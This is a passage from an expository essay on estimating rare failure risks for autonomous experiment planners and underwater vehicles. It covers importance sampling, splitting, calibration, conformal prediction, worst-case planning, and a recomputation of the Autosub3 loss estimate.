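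A laboratory that runs four experiments a day could complete 299 in under three months, but 30,000 would take about 20 years. Vehicles accumulate trials even more slowly. Autosub3's risk model drew on 43 missions over three years. Even if all of them had been faultless, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 7%, and only for missions in open water.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a laboratory makes 30 batches of each of ten mixtures, and an unstable mixture would fail every time. If none of the 300 batches fails, the laboratory still has only ten independent tests for instability, and it can't rule out that 26% of new mixtures are unstable.

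Repairs also complicate the count, because after a failure a team usually fixes the cause and wants to disregard the failed run. That is reasonable only if the fix works. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, point out that earlier research had not examined how reliably experts judge whether a fix will work. They show that, with a modest amount of operating data, a statistical model can estimate the probability that a fault won't return. When the Autosub team deleted the faults from the mission with the bad steering motor, it in effect assumed that its repairs would certainly work. If a repair has an 80% chance of working, the analyst should keep a fifth of the fault's original contribution to the risk.

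### Simulating rare failures

Computers can easily do 30,000 runs, but demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million would still take about three million runs without a failure. Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate to account for that.

In importance sampling, the simulator draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each result a correspondingly smaller weight. Suppose a strong current occurs on one dive in 1,000 and causes a collision on a tenth of those dives, so that collisions from this cause happen on one dive in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 dives would contain about one such collision, too few for a good estimate. Simulating 1,000 dives that all have a strong current would produce about 100 collisions. Dividing this 10% collision rate by 1,000 gives the same answer,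 1 in 10,000, with far less random error.

Another method, splitting, estimates the probability of a collision in stages. The simulator first estimates how often the vehicle drifts within 20 metres of a wall. It then starts many new runs from those positions to estimate how often the vehicle gets within 10 metres, and continues with shorter distances until the vehicle hits the wall. If each of six stages has a probability of 10%, multiplying them gives a collision probability of one in a million, although no stage needs more than about 1,000 runs.

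Both methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real vehicle's. If strong currents really occur on one dive in 200, the importance-sampling estimate is five times too low. Neither method can reveal a collision caused by a software fault that the simulator doesn't include, however large the sample.

### Checking predictions against results

A predictor is calibrated if events that it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. To check this, a laboratory can group its past predictions by size and compare the predicted failure rate in each group with the actual one. If it has made 1,000 runs with a predicted risk of 0.5% each, about five should have failed. If the predictions were right, ten or more failures would happen only about 3% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to raise the predictions.

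Calibration has three main limits. Checking it requires observing enough failures, so it needs the large samples described above. Calibration is also an average, so if half of a laboratory's runs have a 0.1% risk and half have a 1.9% risk, a predictor that always gives 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the low-risk runs from the high-risk ones. Finally, planning tends to select plans whose risk has been underestimated, so calibration has to be checked on the plans the agent chose, not on a random sample of candidates.

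Conformal prediction, which the 2026 path-planning method uses to set its safety margins, needs more data for stricter guarantees. In its standard form, a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 past examples, and a 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999.

Analysts can also calibrate experts by asking them questions whose answers the analysts already know, then giving more weight to those who do well. This performance is a better basis for weighting than the experts' own confidence, which the Autosub study used. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies since 2006 that used such calibration questions. One, on nitrogen removal in Chesapeake Bay, had nine experts and 11 questions. But 11 questions are too few to show whether someone can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

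Scientific conclusions need the same kind of check. Hassoon and Dredze note that an agent with a wrong model can become confident of a wrong answer and stop experimenting, so they recommend reporting both when an agent stops and how often it is right.

### Planning against a range of models

If nobody knows the right probabilities, the designer can give the planner a set of plausible models, $\mathcal{M}$, and require the plan to meet the limit under all of them:

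$$er_m(b_0, \pi) \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}$$

In the calorimetry example, the plan that tests first had a 0.5% risk. That figure assumed that 10% of new mixtures are unstable, that the test misses 10% of those, and that an unstable mixture runs away half the time. Suppose the laboratory is sure only of the last number. The risk could then be any of these:

| | Test misses 10% | Test misses 20% |
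|---|---|---|
| 5% of mixtures unstable | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 20% of mixtures unstable | 1% | 2% |

If the four models are equally likely, the average risk is 0.94%, so the plan passes a 1% limit. It fails if the limit must hold under every model, because the worst case is 2%. Adding a second, independent test would lower the worst case to 0.4%, but it would require another unit for the test and lead to some more rejected batches.

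Averaging over the models gives the right risk for a single campaign if the models are weighted correctly. Over many campaigns, the average hides the model error they all share. If the true risk is 2% per campaign, 20 campaigns have a 33% chance of at least one runaway, and lucky choices of mixtures won't bring the rate back to the average.

The worst-case rule lets a far-fetched model block a plan as easily as a likely one, so a designer who adds enough pessimistic models will stop all experiments. The rule also doesn't protect against possibilities outside the set of models. For example, if both tests miss the same impurity, the second adds nothing and the worst case stays at 2%, but the planner can find this out only if the set includes a model in which the tests' errors are linked. W-MCTS replaces the set with a single model-error constant, which someone still has to choose.

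### Small trials and near misses

A cautious team starts with trials in which a failure would do little harm. These trials reveal many mistakes, but the danger may depend on scale. A vessel ten times as wide as a flask of the same shape has a tenth as much surface for each litre of contents, so it cools much more slowly, and a mixture that stays cool in the flask can overheat uncontrollably in the vessel.

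Field trials have the same limit. The University of Gothenburg's underwater vehicle Ran worked under Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier in January 2024. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* explains that such missions begin near the bottom and outside the ice, and get gradually harder until the vehicle is measuring water right next to the ice. Ran completed several dives this way but didn't return from the last one planned. The staged approach probably let it collect more data before the loss, but success at one stage doesn't establish the risk of the next.

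Near misses provide evidence about the risk of a disaster before one happens. The Autosub3 fault list records near misses, since none of its faults destroyed the vehicle. Suppose a laboratory has recorded its robot's gripper dropping one vial in 2,000, and staff judge that one dropped vial in 50 would injure someone. The estimated risk is then one injury per 100,000 vials. The laboratory can measure the drop rate within weeks. Staff must still judge how often a dropped vial would cause injury, but that is a narrower question than the total risk.

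Fault counts depend on how people collect them. Autosub3 had 1.6 faults per mission and Autosub2 had 0.23, mostly because Autosub3's missions were longer. Per kilometre, Autosub3 had only about 30% more faults, which Brito and Griffiths attribute to deliberately severe tests. Similarly, a laboratory that looks harder for faults will seem less safe than one that ignores them. Griffiths and Trembanis call for operators to share their faults and losses openly, because experts who know what earlier faults led to may give less biased estimates.

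### The dispute over false confidence

The Autosub case gives critics of numerical limits plenty of support. Griffiths and Trembanis themselves describe the probability of losing a vehicle as a "trans-scientific" question, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that people can state in scientific terms but can't settle by science alone. Writing "10%" in a planning document doesn't change that, and it hides how people arrived at the number. In this case, the number depended on two optimists, a choice of averaging formula and a monitored distance that was adjusted until the answer was acceptable.

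*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, a later study, adapts the experts' judgements to different ice conditions. It shows the whole spread of judgements for each environment, because merging them into one probability would give "a false sense of confidence". It is also tempting to use the calculation as advocacy, and Brito and Griffiths count it as a benefit that a risk model can help in "building an argument in favour of a mission". A software planner adds to the problem because it can't detect the doubts in an expert's voice.

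The usual alternative, however, is for people on a ship to decide that a dive looks safe enough. Brito and Griffiths describe that process as highly subjective, and the experts often have no statistics on past failures. Their confidence can be just as false, and this is harder to detect because they never state what they expect. Autosub2 sailed without a formal risk procedure, which the inquiry treated as a weakness. The Autosub3 team had stated probabilities that it could revise after the collision, and Brito could later compare the predictions with what happened and reject the optimistic model.

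The reply is the stronger argument if someone does the checking. It also implies that a planner should receive a range of failure probabilities, and that a plan that could injure people should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable at the pessimistic end of that range. Physical safeguards should stay in place for the failures that the estimate leaves out.

The 9% estimate for Autosub3's last two dives shows what checking can find. Brito and Griffiths publish the survival curve behind it:

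$$S(r) = e^{-(r/3055)^{0.5716}}$$

The plan was to monitor the vehicle for 48 km and then send it about 100 km under the ice. Their figures of about 5% per dive and 9% for both dives match $S(100)/S(48)$, which counts the 48 km as part of the 100. If the 100 km came after the monitoring, the right ratio is $S(148)/S(48)$, and the risk was about 8% per dive and 15% for both. The dives covered totals of 157 and 167 km, which fits the second reading better. The director might well have approved a 15% risk for such an important discovery, but that is a different decision from approving 9%.
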